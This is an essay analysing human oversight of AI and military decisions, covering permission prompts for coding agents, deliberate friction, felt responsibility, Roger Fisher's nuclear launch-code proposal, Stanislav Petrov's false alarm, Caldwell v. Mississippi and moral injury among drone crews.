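# Deliberate friction and felt responsibility as safeguards in human oversight of AI decisions

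## Human review, friction and felt responsibility explained

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements by which people monitor, approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. In the most familiar arrangement, a system proposes an action and one person has to agree before it happens. For example, when a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software on someone's behalf) is about to delete a directory of files, it shows the programmer the command and waits for approval or refusal. A caseworker is in much the same position when a program marks a benefit claim as fraudulent, and so is an officer when a targeting system marks a vehicle. The stakes differ enormously, but in each case a person (the reviewer) decides whether to act on a recommendation that may lead to harm.

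People who write such rules usually expect the reviewer to feel responsible for the outcome and therefore take care. They also expect the pause, however short, to give the reviewer a chance to catch a mistake. Neither is guaranteed. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. A test on 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Even so, the refusal rate is low for a safeguard that depends on people rejecting dangerous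 commands.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Writers on autonomous weapons say a human is "in the loop" when a reviewer must approve each action before the system takes it. A supervisor "on the loop" lets the system act but can stop it, so not intervening counts as consent. People can also set limits beforehand, such as which files an agent may touch or which area a drone may search, and let the system run within them without anyone watching each step.

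The Pentagon's categories for weapons match these only roughly. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised ones, which need no further input but let an operator override them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains. The Department of Defense requires all these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that US officials have deliberately left vague. The definitions date from 2023 and may change, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security announced an order for an updated directive.

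The same hardware can operate under different forms of oversight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril markets it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each target. A change of orders could turn the same drone into an autonomous weapon.

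Coding agents have moved the other way, from approval towards supervision and preset limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, by default, the agent asked before running commands or changing files. Many users moved away from this on their own. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on Anthropic's usage data, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for the newer users. This looks more like a switch to supervision than neglect, although interruption rates alone cannot show whether people stepped in at the right moments. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on several plans. It blocks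 actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Approval requires people to pay attention at every step, supervision requires them to notice trouble in time, and preset limits require them to have foreseen it. The size of what they review may also matter. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. Perhaps they read plans more carefully, but plans are also easier to disagree with as a matter of taste, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of care.

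### What counts as friction

Friction is time, effort or extra consent that the designers of a procedure deliberately require before an action can go ahead. Slow software does not qualify, because nobody chose the slowness as a safeguard. The simplest form is delay, such as an approve button that stays inactive for ten seconds or a payment that the bank holds overnight. Effort means the reviewer must do more than click, for instance write down a reason. Extra consent means someone else must also agree.

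*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several forms of "strategic friction" for AI agents. In one, reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Another prompts users at high-stakes moments with a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" A third prevents the agent from taking a consequential path until the user has explicitly verified the step. The paper puts review by a second person under a separate heading, the design of decisions, but this also adds friction because someone has to wait for a colleague to sign off.

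Each form of friction helps in a different way. A delay gives the reviewer time to examine the evidence, but the reviewer may just wait for it to end. A task that requires effort, such as writing a reason, is harder to complete without thinking, though people can still type "looks fine". A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. All of these measures slow harmless actions as well as harmful ones, and because harmless actions are usually far more common, most of the added time and effort is spent on them.

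### Felt, moral and legal responsibility

Felt responsibility is a person's sense that they must answer for an outcome. Researchers mostly measure this psychological state by asking people about it. Moral responsibility concerns whether praise or blame would be appropriate, regardless of what the person feels. Legal responsibility depends on the rules of a particular legal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes liability as mainly about who caused the harm and who must pay for it.

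Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share at least two conditions. The first is that the person had some influence on the outcome, which computing makes hard to trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, weak testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any single person. The second condition is knowledge. We tend to excuse people who could not have known that their action would lead to harm, which raises questions about judges who pass sentence with the help of a risk score whose calculation they do not fully understand. Philosophers also dispute whether blame requires a person to be aware of doing wrong or only to be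 capable of becoming aware, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains. The answer affects whether we can blame a reviewer who approved a file without opening it. Many accounts also require that the person was free to act otherwise.

How responsible a person feels can differ from how much they are to blame and from who has to pay. A caseworker who closes two hundred claims in an afternoon may feel little responsibility for them and still be to blame for the ones decided wrongly. An operator may feel terrible about a failure that nobody in that position could have prevented. The employer may have to pay in both cases.

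In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency the screen showed six possible actions, and simulated decision support left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the last round the drone crashed whatever anyone did. People with a single option then rated their own moral responsibility lower than the other groups rated theirs, and they also felt that they had known less and caused less. Yet they had made better decisions in the earlier rounds, because the software had left them only the correct option. A design can therefore lower felt responsibility while improving results, and the reverse is equally possible. Moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs, shows that a decision weighed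 on someone, but not whether this made the decision any better.

### The chain from error to refusal

For review to stop a harmful action, three things have to happen. The reviewer notices that something is wrong, is willing to refuse, and the refusal takes effect. As probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(notices) × P(refuses, having noticed) × P(refusal takes effect)

The three links closely match the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Noticing requires epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation and the available remedies. Willingness requires "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. Effect requires causal power, which a reviewer lacks if the stop button is broken or managers ignore objections by default. The paper also requires self-control,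 since an exhausted or distracted person may fail at any point. In this scheme, a reviewer with knowledge, causal power and self-control is morally responsible, but is effective only with the right intentions as well. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break the process down further. Before a reviewer can notice an error, the relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must pick it out and interpret it correctly.

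If, hypothetically, a reviewer notices 60% of harmful actions and refuses 70% of those, and 90% of the refusals take effect, review stops about 38% of harmful actions (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378). More than six in ten still go through, although none of the three figures looks alarming alone. If the reviewer becomes perfectly willing to refuse whatever looks wrong, the share stopped rises to 54% (0.6 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.54). More willingness alone cannot raise it further, because a conscientious person has no reason to refuse an action that looks fine. Automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation or missing what it missed despite other available evidence that it is wrong, reduces the share of harmful actions the reviewer notices.

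The ceiling holds only if the other two links stay fixed, and they may not. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who feel accountable may make more effort to inform themselves. If feeling accountable raised noticing from 0.6 to 0.7 and willingness from 0.7 to 0.9, review would stop 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57% of errors, which is above the ceiling. Much of the case for felt responsibility therefore depends on whether it makes people look harder or only changes what they do about errors they would have seen anyway.

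Article 14 of the EU's AI Act focuses on what people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, including understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. Sterz and colleagues find little in the text about the reviewer's intentions, though they think the Act's penalties may provide some motive.

### Selective restraint

A reviewer could easily exceed the 54% ceiling by refusing everything. In the invented example, that would stop 90% of harmful actions, but also 90% of all other actions. This would not be good review, because refusals can also harm people. An air-defence officer who never approves a launch will let real missiles through, and a bank clerk who blocks every transfer will leave people unable to pay their rent.

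Selective restraint means refusing harmful actions more often without an equal increase in refusals of harmless ones. Testing for it requires comparing the probability of refusal when an action is harmful with the probability when it is harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are harmful. The reviewer in the example refuses 42% of the harmful ones (0.6 × 0.7), or 21, and we can assume 2% of the harmless ones, or 19. If a stern briefing about consequences raises those rates to 52% and 12%, the reviewer refuses 26 harmful actions and 114 harmless ones. That is five more correct refusals and 95 more mistaken ones, and the gap between the two rates is still 40 percentage points, so the briefing has made the reviewer more reluctant but not more selective. It would have produced selective restraint if it had raised the first rate to 52% and left the second at 2%.

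Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, and signal detection theory makes the same distinction more precise. It separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they refuse. The usual measure of the first, d′, converts the refusal rates for harmful and safe actions into scores on the normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. This gives z(0.42) − z(0.02), or about 1.85, before the briefing and z(0.52) − z(0.12), or about 1.23, afterwards. By this measure, the reviewer became worse at telling harmful actions from safe ones, despite refusing more of the harmful ones. For the same reason, the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test doesn't show how well the testers could tell harmful commands from safe ones unless we also know how often they refused safe commands.

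### Which link each safeguard works on

| Safeguard | Link it aims at | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before approval | Noticing | Gives time to look at the evidence |
| Recording one's own judgment first | Noticing | Keeps the system's answer from colouring the reviewer's |
| Practice on known errors | Noticing | Teaches what mistakes look like |
| Naming an answerable person | Willingness, perhaps noticing | Makes the outcome feel like one's own |
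| Removing targets that reward quick approval | Willingness | Makes refusal cheaper for the reviewer |
| Consent of a second person | Noticing and willingness | Gives a second chance to catch and refuse |
| Blocking the action until someone approves it | Effect | Makes a refusal binding |
| Stop button, power to reverse | Effect | Lets a late refusal still count |

The third column lists intentions, and a safeguard can fail to strengthen the link it targets or can weaken another. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, reviewers who must file a report after every override may let an output stand that they believe is wrong, because they doubt they could justify overriding it. A rule meant to make them answerable would then make them less willing to refuse. The job itself may matter more than any single rule. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes that motivating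 and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely, though designers can do little about a reviewer with a conflicting interest.

The table omits limits set beforehand because they work without the reviewer. An agent with no access to the customer database cannot delete it, whether or not anyone is paying attention. But these limits prevent only the harms that somebody anticipated, and a person must still notice any harm the agent does within them.

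## The argument that a grave decision should weigh on someone

In March 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a US president who wanted to launch nuclear weapons should first have to kill someone by hand. In Fisher's description, an officer accompanies the president with the launch codes in a case. Fisher wanted to put the code in a small capsule and implant it next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would carry a heavy butcher knife, and the president would have to kill the volunteer to get the code.

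Fisher had been a pilot in the Second World War, worked on the Camp David Accords and advised both sides during the Iran hostage crisis (Galchen, 2025, *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?*). The proposal was meant to solve what Fisher called "the problem of distancing" (quoted in a mailing-list post by Farber, 2017, *Roger Fisher in The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 1981*). Fisher pictured a president at a staff meeting treating war as an abstract question and approving a numbered plan in code words. Having to look at one innocent person and kill them would make the president realize what the order meant. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were appalled and said this would distort the president's judgment: "He might never push the button" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2012, *The Heart of Deterrence*).

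The scheme could work only through feeling, because the president would learn nothing new by using the knife, and one more death hardly changes a calculation that already includes tens of millions. Wellerstein discusses it alongside a mid-1980s suggestion by the physicist Owen Chamberlain that the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower send a family member to live in the other. Chamberlain's plan would instead have given those leaders something of their own to lose, which might restrain even a leader who felt nothing for strangers.

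The Pentagon's objection deserves more respect than it usually gets. If no nuclear launch could ever be right, we want a president who never pushes the button. But if the threat of retaliation prevents attacks, an enemy who knows about the knife may stop believing the threat. Task & Purpose reports that many commentators reject the scheme because it would damage the credibility of deterrence. The knife also tests how ruthless a president is rather than whether the launch is justified, so a ruthless president could pass and a gentle one fail in either case. In the terms used earlier, Fisher's friends were saying that the scheme would produce restraint without selective restraint.

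### Four premises and their objections

Fisher's scheme is an extreme version of an argument that many people make more quietly when they want a human to approve a lethal strike, or any other grave act. It has four premises:

1. People who decide on a harmful act feel the weight of the harm.
2. That weight makes them refuse wrongful harm in particular.
3. Their refusal can change what happens.
4. Automation takes the weight away.

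If all four hold, then automating such a decision removes a safeguard, even if the machine is accurate.

People making grave decisions often don't feel their weight in proportion to the harm. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 US participants, in which several psychological mechanisms increased support for nuclear strikes. One was psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. The participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions, so presidents or officers might respond differently. Fisher could have accepted the finding, since numbing is the reason for bringing one death so close. But that reply limits the premise, because it makes the weight depend on how a decision is presented, and a reviewer who sees targets as rows in a table may feel very little.

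The claim about wrongful harm in particular is harder to defend, because feeling can push people towards violence as well as away from it. In the same experiments, people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. Someone deciding whether to strike may feel the deaths that refusing would allow, and may feel them more strongly than the deaths of strangers if the people at risk are on their own side.

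Feeling responsible for a decision also doesn't tell anyone what is true. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the team to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately took responsibility for the decision in a report to the commander. Ramos was ready to answer for the result, but all the evidence available beforehand had supported firing. Ramos concedes that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still argues that a human should decide, because ground combat requires people to judge intent and context.

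Defenders of the premise can still make the weaker claim that feeling the weight of a decision makes reviewers act on their doubts or look harder for reasons to doubt. Looking harder would have helped Ramos's platoon more than acting on doubts. Experiments on restraint bear on this claim more directly than anecdotes from war.

Whether refusal changes anything depends on who refuses. In Fisher's scheme it does, because only the president can order the launch. People further down have less power. Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* points out that people in nuclear operations who question a president's fitness to decide get fired. A manager can also give a refused case to a more compliant colleague. Still, reluctance can have an effect if enough people share it. *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* notes that the US has had a chronic shortage of drone operators.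 Others attribute the shortage to stress and long shifts, but the paper suggests that the prospect of moral injury may also put people off the job. With too few operators, a government can carry out fewer strikes. That would be a form of restraint, but it would prevent justified strikes as well as unjustified ones.

Accounts from drone operators give some reason to doubt the last premise, that automation takes the weight away, though it sounds like common sense. Critics of armed drones made a similar prediction about distance, expecting crews who killed through a screen to treat it as a video game. Enemark finds that the few operators who have spoken publicly generally reject the comparison. Scott Swanson, who fired a missile from a drone over Afghanistan in October 2001, wrote thirteen years later that the sight of a body thrown by the blast had stayed with him. Even a small part in a very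 large operation can weigh heavily. Renic and Schwarz recount in *Crimes of Dispassion* that Claude Eatherly, a US pilot with a relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima, felt immense guilt.

But Swanson and Eatherly both knew what they had taken part in. The German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote to Eatherly, worried about people who contribute to terrible acts unknowingly and indirectly, like parts of a machine. Someone who sets a targeting system's limits in advance and never learns whom it killed is closer to Anders's case than to Swanson's. So remote control need not remove the weight of the decision, but handing over the choice of target probably can. Feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily make decisions worse, though. In the simulated drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people whose software left them one option felt less responsible but made better decisions.

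### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons usually have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. On 26 September 1983 Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge at the command centre for the early-warning satellites when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He told his superiors, correctly, that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered it.

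Petrov's account of his motive fits the argument very well, because he felt the weight of a possible catastrophe and refused to start it. He told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that he had put the chance of a real attack at 50-50 but had not wanted to be responsible for a third world war. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said he knew that nobody would be able to correct any mistake he made.

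But the odds he gave would have supported the same choice without any dread. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, A the cost of confirming a false alarm and B the cost of dismissing a real attack. Dismissing the alarm is better when

(1 − p) × A > p × B

and at p = 0.5 this reduces to A > B. Petrov could not have stopped real missiles by reporting them. Dismissing them would have cost Soviet leaders warning time, whereas confirming a false alarm might, as he saw it, have started a nuclear war. Anyone who compared the two errors that way would lean towards dismissal. Perhaps the dread was how Petrov registered the difference, though he could also have worked it out coldly.

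Petrov also had evidence that the alert was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later said his main reason was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage, not five missiles. He had been trained to expect an all-out assault and didn't fully trust the new satellite system, as WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) explains. Radar operators told him they saw nothing. Even the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, who had been taught to obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

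Reluctance alone could not have helped Petrov distinguish a false alarm from a real attack, because an officer who could not bear to start a war would have dismissed both. Petrov doubted the alarm because it reported only a few missiles, radar showed nothing, and he knew the system, which he had helped to install. Felt responsibility may have made him willing to act on those doubts.

It is also uncertain how much depended on him. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the first alarm apparently went up the whole chain of command automatically and that someone would probably have recognized it as false anyway. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. On Podvig's account, the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. This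 can't be certain, because the Soviet record is fragmentary and relies heavily on memoirs and interviews. But Podvig also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent a combat alert order to about thirty missile command centres, and all but one recognized it as an error.

Reviewers who rely on AI may lack that familiarity with how their systems fail. Keating recounts a CNN report from September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies war games at Stanford, told Keating that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. An officer relying on such an assessment could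 feel the full weight of a possible war with China and still have no reason to doubt it.

### Jurors and firing squads

American law has a position on who should feel the weight of a decision, at least when a jury decides whether someone should die. Bobby Caldwell shot and killed the owner of a small grocery store in Mississippi during a robbery. At sentencing, his lawyers asked the jurors for mercy and told them that they held a life in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair. "Your job is reviewable," he told them, and the judge agreed in front of the jury that a higher court would automatically review a death sentence. The jury sentenced Caldwell to death. Mississippi's highest court then split 4–4 over the sentence, which left it in place.

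In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the justices threw the sentence out. A death sentence is unconstitutional, they held, if the people who imposed it had been led to believe that the responsibility for deciding whether death was appropriate lay elsewhere. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion gave four reasons why such a belief makes the sentence unreliable and biased towards death:

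- An appeal court can't take over the decision. It doesn't see the witnesses or the defendant, and it generally presumes that the jury was right.
- Jurors who are not convinced that death is right may vote for it anyway to "send a message", trusting the higher court to correct them.
- Only a death sentence gets this review. A juror who wants to pass the decision to someone else can do so only by voting for death.
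- Jurors in an unfamiliar and painful position will find it attractive to think that their role is small, and those who want a death sentence can use the prospect of review to win over those who are reluctant.

The point about the direction of review also applies beyond juries. Suppose an agency rechecks every benefit claim that its caseworkers stop but never rechecks the ones they pay. A caseworker who is unsure and wants someone else to decide then has to stop the claim. The rechecks may well protect claimants, but they also bias the first decision towards stopping claims, which is the harm they are meant to prevent.

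However, the case is limited evidence for the four-premise argument. The Court assumed, without testing it, that jurors who feel an "awesome responsibility" will decide more reliably. It vacated the sentence because it could not say that the prosecutor's words had had *no* effect. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, limited the ruling by adding that courts may still give jurors accurate information about what happens after sentencing, since the fault lay in misleading them. The rule prohibits reducing jurors' sense of responsibility by misleading them about their role, but it does not require anyone to intensify that feeling.

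At the other end of the same process, executioners have done almost the opposite. In a well-known version of the firing squad, someone loads one of the rifles with a blank and doesn't tell the shooters which. With five rifles and one blank, each shooter has a one-in-five chance of having fired the blank. The prisoner dies either way, so the blank can only change what each shooter is able to believe afterwards.

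The custom suggests that whoever devised it thought killing would weigh on people, perhaps enough to make some refuse. It doesn't show that the shooters felt better, or that they would have refused without it. More importantly, their reluctance would be a poor safeguard against wrongful executions. The shooters haven't heard the evidence, so a squad that found the task unbearable would spare the guilty as often as the innocent. Jurors, who have heard the evidence, can choose a lesser sentence. If the weight improves decisions at all, it should do so when it falls on someone who can examine the case and refuse.

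Many reviewers of automated recommendations are somewhere between a juror and a member of a firing squad. An officer who can look at the underlying images, ask questions and call off a strike is much like a juror. An officer who gets a set of coordinates and twenty seconds is closer to a member of a firing squad, and making that officer feel worse does little to protect the people at those coordinates.

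### Whether it is right to impose the burden

Even if distress improved decisions, we could still object to causing it. Under Fisher's scheme, the president must kill a volunteer, all to produce a state of mind. Milder versions raise the same problem. An employer who makes a job painful so that workers will be more careful is using their suffering as a tool.

Whether the burden is justified depends largely on whether it comes from showing people the truth about their decision or from inflicting a further harm. Showing an operator what a strike will do, and afterwards what it did, lets the operator understand their own act. This may be distressing, as honest information often is. Making someone stab a colleague adds a harm that the decision did not otherwise involve. *Caldwell* supports only the first kind of burden. Power and consent matter too. Presidents seek an office that they know includes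 the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Fisher put the burden on the person with the most control over that decision. Junior operators may carry as much distress with far less say over which wars they fight or whom they watch.

Enemark considers the harm that killing may do to the operator. Under the usual "sword" approach to military ethics, the rules protect potential victims by requiring soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid causing excessive harm. A "shield" approach aims to protect the humanity and moral wellbeing of those who kill. Enemark regards drone operators as moral agents, who may judge that a killing was wrong even though the laws and principles of war allowed it. If such killing injures them morally, they too are among its potential victims, which is a further reason for restraint, although published surveys have not found drone crews especially prone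 to psychological problems. Enemark treats distress as a harm to prevent, whereas Fisher would cause it in order to prevent killing.

Treating operators as moral agents leaves a hard case. Suppose a truck carrying a bomb is heading for a crowded market. The driver is alone on an empty road, and the evidence is as strong as it can be. The operator, still shaken by what the camera showed after the last strike, refuses to fire, and thirty people die. We may not want to punish the operator, and a decent army would let people step away before they reach that point. But the refusal was a mistake, and the weight the operator felt helped cause it. Respecting the operator's conscience doesn't make those deaths matter less. Marcus Schulzke, whom Enemark cites for the opposing view, sees a moral advantage in distance because operators who are in no danger can safely work under much stricter rules than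 frightened soldiers on the ground.

Someone who cares mainly about the number of wrongful deaths would prefer the system that causes fewer, even if nobody grieves over them. Suppose that human crews cause 30 wrongful deaths in every 1,000 strikes and grieve over them, while an automated system causes 20 and nobody grieves. Choosing the crews would mean ten more deaths so that an operator could feel their weight, which would be hard to justify to the families. On the other side, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, has asked who would lose sleep over killing if machines did it. In the lecture covered by Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, he also said that the challenge was to use the technology in more precise and humane ways and "not lose our humanity in the process".

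Part of Scharre's worry can be measured in deaths. If killing troubles nobody, governments may do more of it. With the invented figures above, an automated system that doubles the number of strikes by making them easier causes 40 wrongful deaths, compared with 30 for the crews. The philosopher Michael Walzer raised a related concern when he called armed drones "dangerously tempting" because they put none of one's own soldiers at risk. So a fair comparison has to include how often a country chooses to strike, for which few people have good numbers, as well as how accurately it does so.

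Some people also think the dead are owed someone who answers for their deaths. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, nobody could justly be held accountable, whether its designers, the commander who deployed it, or the machine itself. In a preprint discussing the argument, Schieman grants that people are still, in an obvious sense, responsible for the lethal robots they release. But Sparrow's argument concerns moral responsibility, and an operator's feelings of guilt would not make anyone justly accountable.

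## Moral injury among drone crews

An operator's guilt can leave a moral injury even if it doesn't determine who is accountable. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, used the term in a 1994 book about patients whose guilt, shame and anger did not fit the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Moral Injury in Elite Sport* recounts that Shay, in a later book, defined it as the lasting harm that follows when someone with legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. Under that definition the wrongdoer is a superior, so a commander who covers up a botched raid could morally injure a soldier who had done nothing wrong.

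In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues extended the concept of moral injury to people's own acts and failures to act, and to wrongs they only witness or learn about. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* describes this as a shift of attention from relationships and shared expectations to damage inside the individual. The broader definition made the concept much easier to apply to drone pilots, whose superiors may have done nothing wrong.

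*The role of measurement in moral injury care* points out that people can suffer moral injury after conduct that complied with the rules of engagement or a medical code of ethics, so the injury is not evidence of wrongdoing. According to Sixta Rinehart's *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (2026), the US Marines use "inner conflict" instead of "moral injury" to avoid suggesting that anyone broke the law.

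PTSD centres on fear. It follows a traumatic event, and its symptoms include reliving the event, avoiding reminders of it and being constantly on edge. Guilt, shame, withdrawal from other people and a loss of meaning are more typical of moral injury. A driver who survived a roadside bomb and now panics at the sight of rubbish by the road has symptoms of PTSD, while a sensor operator who cannot forgive herself for guiding a missile has symptoms of moral injury. Many people have both conditions.

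Sources disagree about whether a drone operator sitting safely in Nevada can have PTSD. In the review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (2026), Xue, Sun and colleagues, doctors at Chinese military hospitals, argue that drone operators often fail to meet the diagnosis's first requirement because nothing threatened their lives. But the current American psychiatric manual also counts exposure to disturbing details through professional duties, as the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* explains, so physical safety doesn't rule out the diagnosis. The manual doesn't classify moral injury as a diagnosis and lists it only among problems that may need a clinician's attention.

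### How researchers measure the two

Most surveys of drone crews have measured PTSD symptoms. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) used a military checklist of 17 symptoms. Respondents rate how much each one has bothered them in the past month, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 17 to 85. Researchers can classify someone as probably having PTSD if the total is 50 or more, or if the symptoms fit the pattern in the diagnostic manual. At the time, that pattern was at least one symptom of reliving, three of avoidance and two of arousal, each rated 3 or higher.

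The choice makes a large difference. Of the 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in the survey, 47 (4.3%) showed the pattern, but only 17 (1.6% of the sample) also reached 50 points. None of the 17 questions is about guilt or shame, so a morally injured operator could still score low.

The Moral Injury Events Scale comes closer. Its nine items cover wrongs that people believe they witnessed or committed, and they preserve Shay's original idea by including betrayal. However, the scale mainly measures exposure to such events. Someone who saw a terrible thing and recovered could still score high, although moral injury is supposed to be lasting.

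### The watch, the strike and the drive home

The Reaper, a large armed drone flown by the US and British air forces, needs a pilot and a sensor operator, who work with a mission intelligence coordinator. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon. The sensor operator controls the cameras and usually guides the missile to its target with a laser. American sensor operators often join straight from school, some at 17, according to Sixta Rinehart. A team near the battlefield launches the aircraft, then hands it to a crew that may be thousands of miles away.

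Much of a drone crew's work is watching. The fullest account is Lee's *The Distance Paradox*, which draws on 90 interviews in the British Reaper community and on time spent with its two squadrons. One pilot described following a target for weeks and learning when he ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. After the strike, the crew stayed overhead and saw people bring the man's body to his wife and children.

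Strikes are physically intense for the crew. Lee sat behind a sensor operator who guided a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the missile's half-minute flight, then said his heart was beating out of his chest. Crews fire only about once for every five or six times they start seeking permission, but for most of them the preparation alone brings a rush of adrenaline.

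Drone crews go home after their shifts. Another sensor operator told Lee that he had spent three happy days canoeing and abseiling with pupils from his local school. Eighteen hours after he returned, he was at work watching someone behead a prisoner, unable to stop it. Soldiers who deploy abroad may get some time to decompress before they see their families, but Duque notes in *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* that drone crews rarely do.

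Crews can also suffer when they hold fire as the rules require. A crew member whom Lee calls Ross said that the strikes that trouble people are the ones that don't happen, for instance because civilians are nearby, since the crew then leaves behind someone who may go on to kill.

### Closeness at a distance

For most of the history of air power, moving further from the enemy meant seeing less of them. Lee begins with James McCudden, a British pilot who shot down a German aircraft in January 1918 from about 100 yards and saw pieces of wood fall off it. By the Second World War, bomber crews at 25,000 feet could see a city burning but no individual people. By 2003 the Royal Air Force could launch a cruise missile from more than 500 kilometres away. The critics who expected drone crews to treat killing as a video game assumed the trend would continue.

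But a camera separates the two kinds of distance. A crew's view of someone depends on the lens and the screen, while they get to know that person better the longer the aircraft stays overhead. Lee estimates that at full resolution a Reaper crew's view is much like McCudden's at 100 yards, and Sixta Rinehart puts the apparent distance at about ten feet. Fast jets usually leave after an attack, whereas a Reaper can stay for hours. Lee quotes Blair and House, who argue that image quality and time spent watching create an attachment to the target that physical distance does not prevent.

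This explains well why distance doesn't necessarily protect crews, but it predicts less well which of them will suffer. Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown drones, interviewed 111 American crew members who had killed people remotely. Neither high-definition video nor extended tracking of the target made a clear difference to their reactions, though both should have made them worse if closeness were the main cause of distress. Reactions were strongest when friendly troops were in danger, or when a strike harmed civilians or nearly did.

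Perhaps even the older cameras showed enough to make a death feel real. Long observation may also have effects that cancel out, since a crew that watches a man build bombs for three weeks may grow attached to his children but also more certain that he is a legitimate target. Campo's interviews can't separate these possibilities, but they suggest that what happens in a strike matters more than how clearly the crew saw the target beforehand.

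### How common the symptoms are

Chappelle and colleagues compare their 4.3% with the 10 to 18% of troops returning from deployment who had PTSD and the fewer than 1% of Air Force drone operators who had a diagnosis in their medical records. On this evidence, PTSD is less common among drone crews than among returning troops, but more common than the crews' medical records show.

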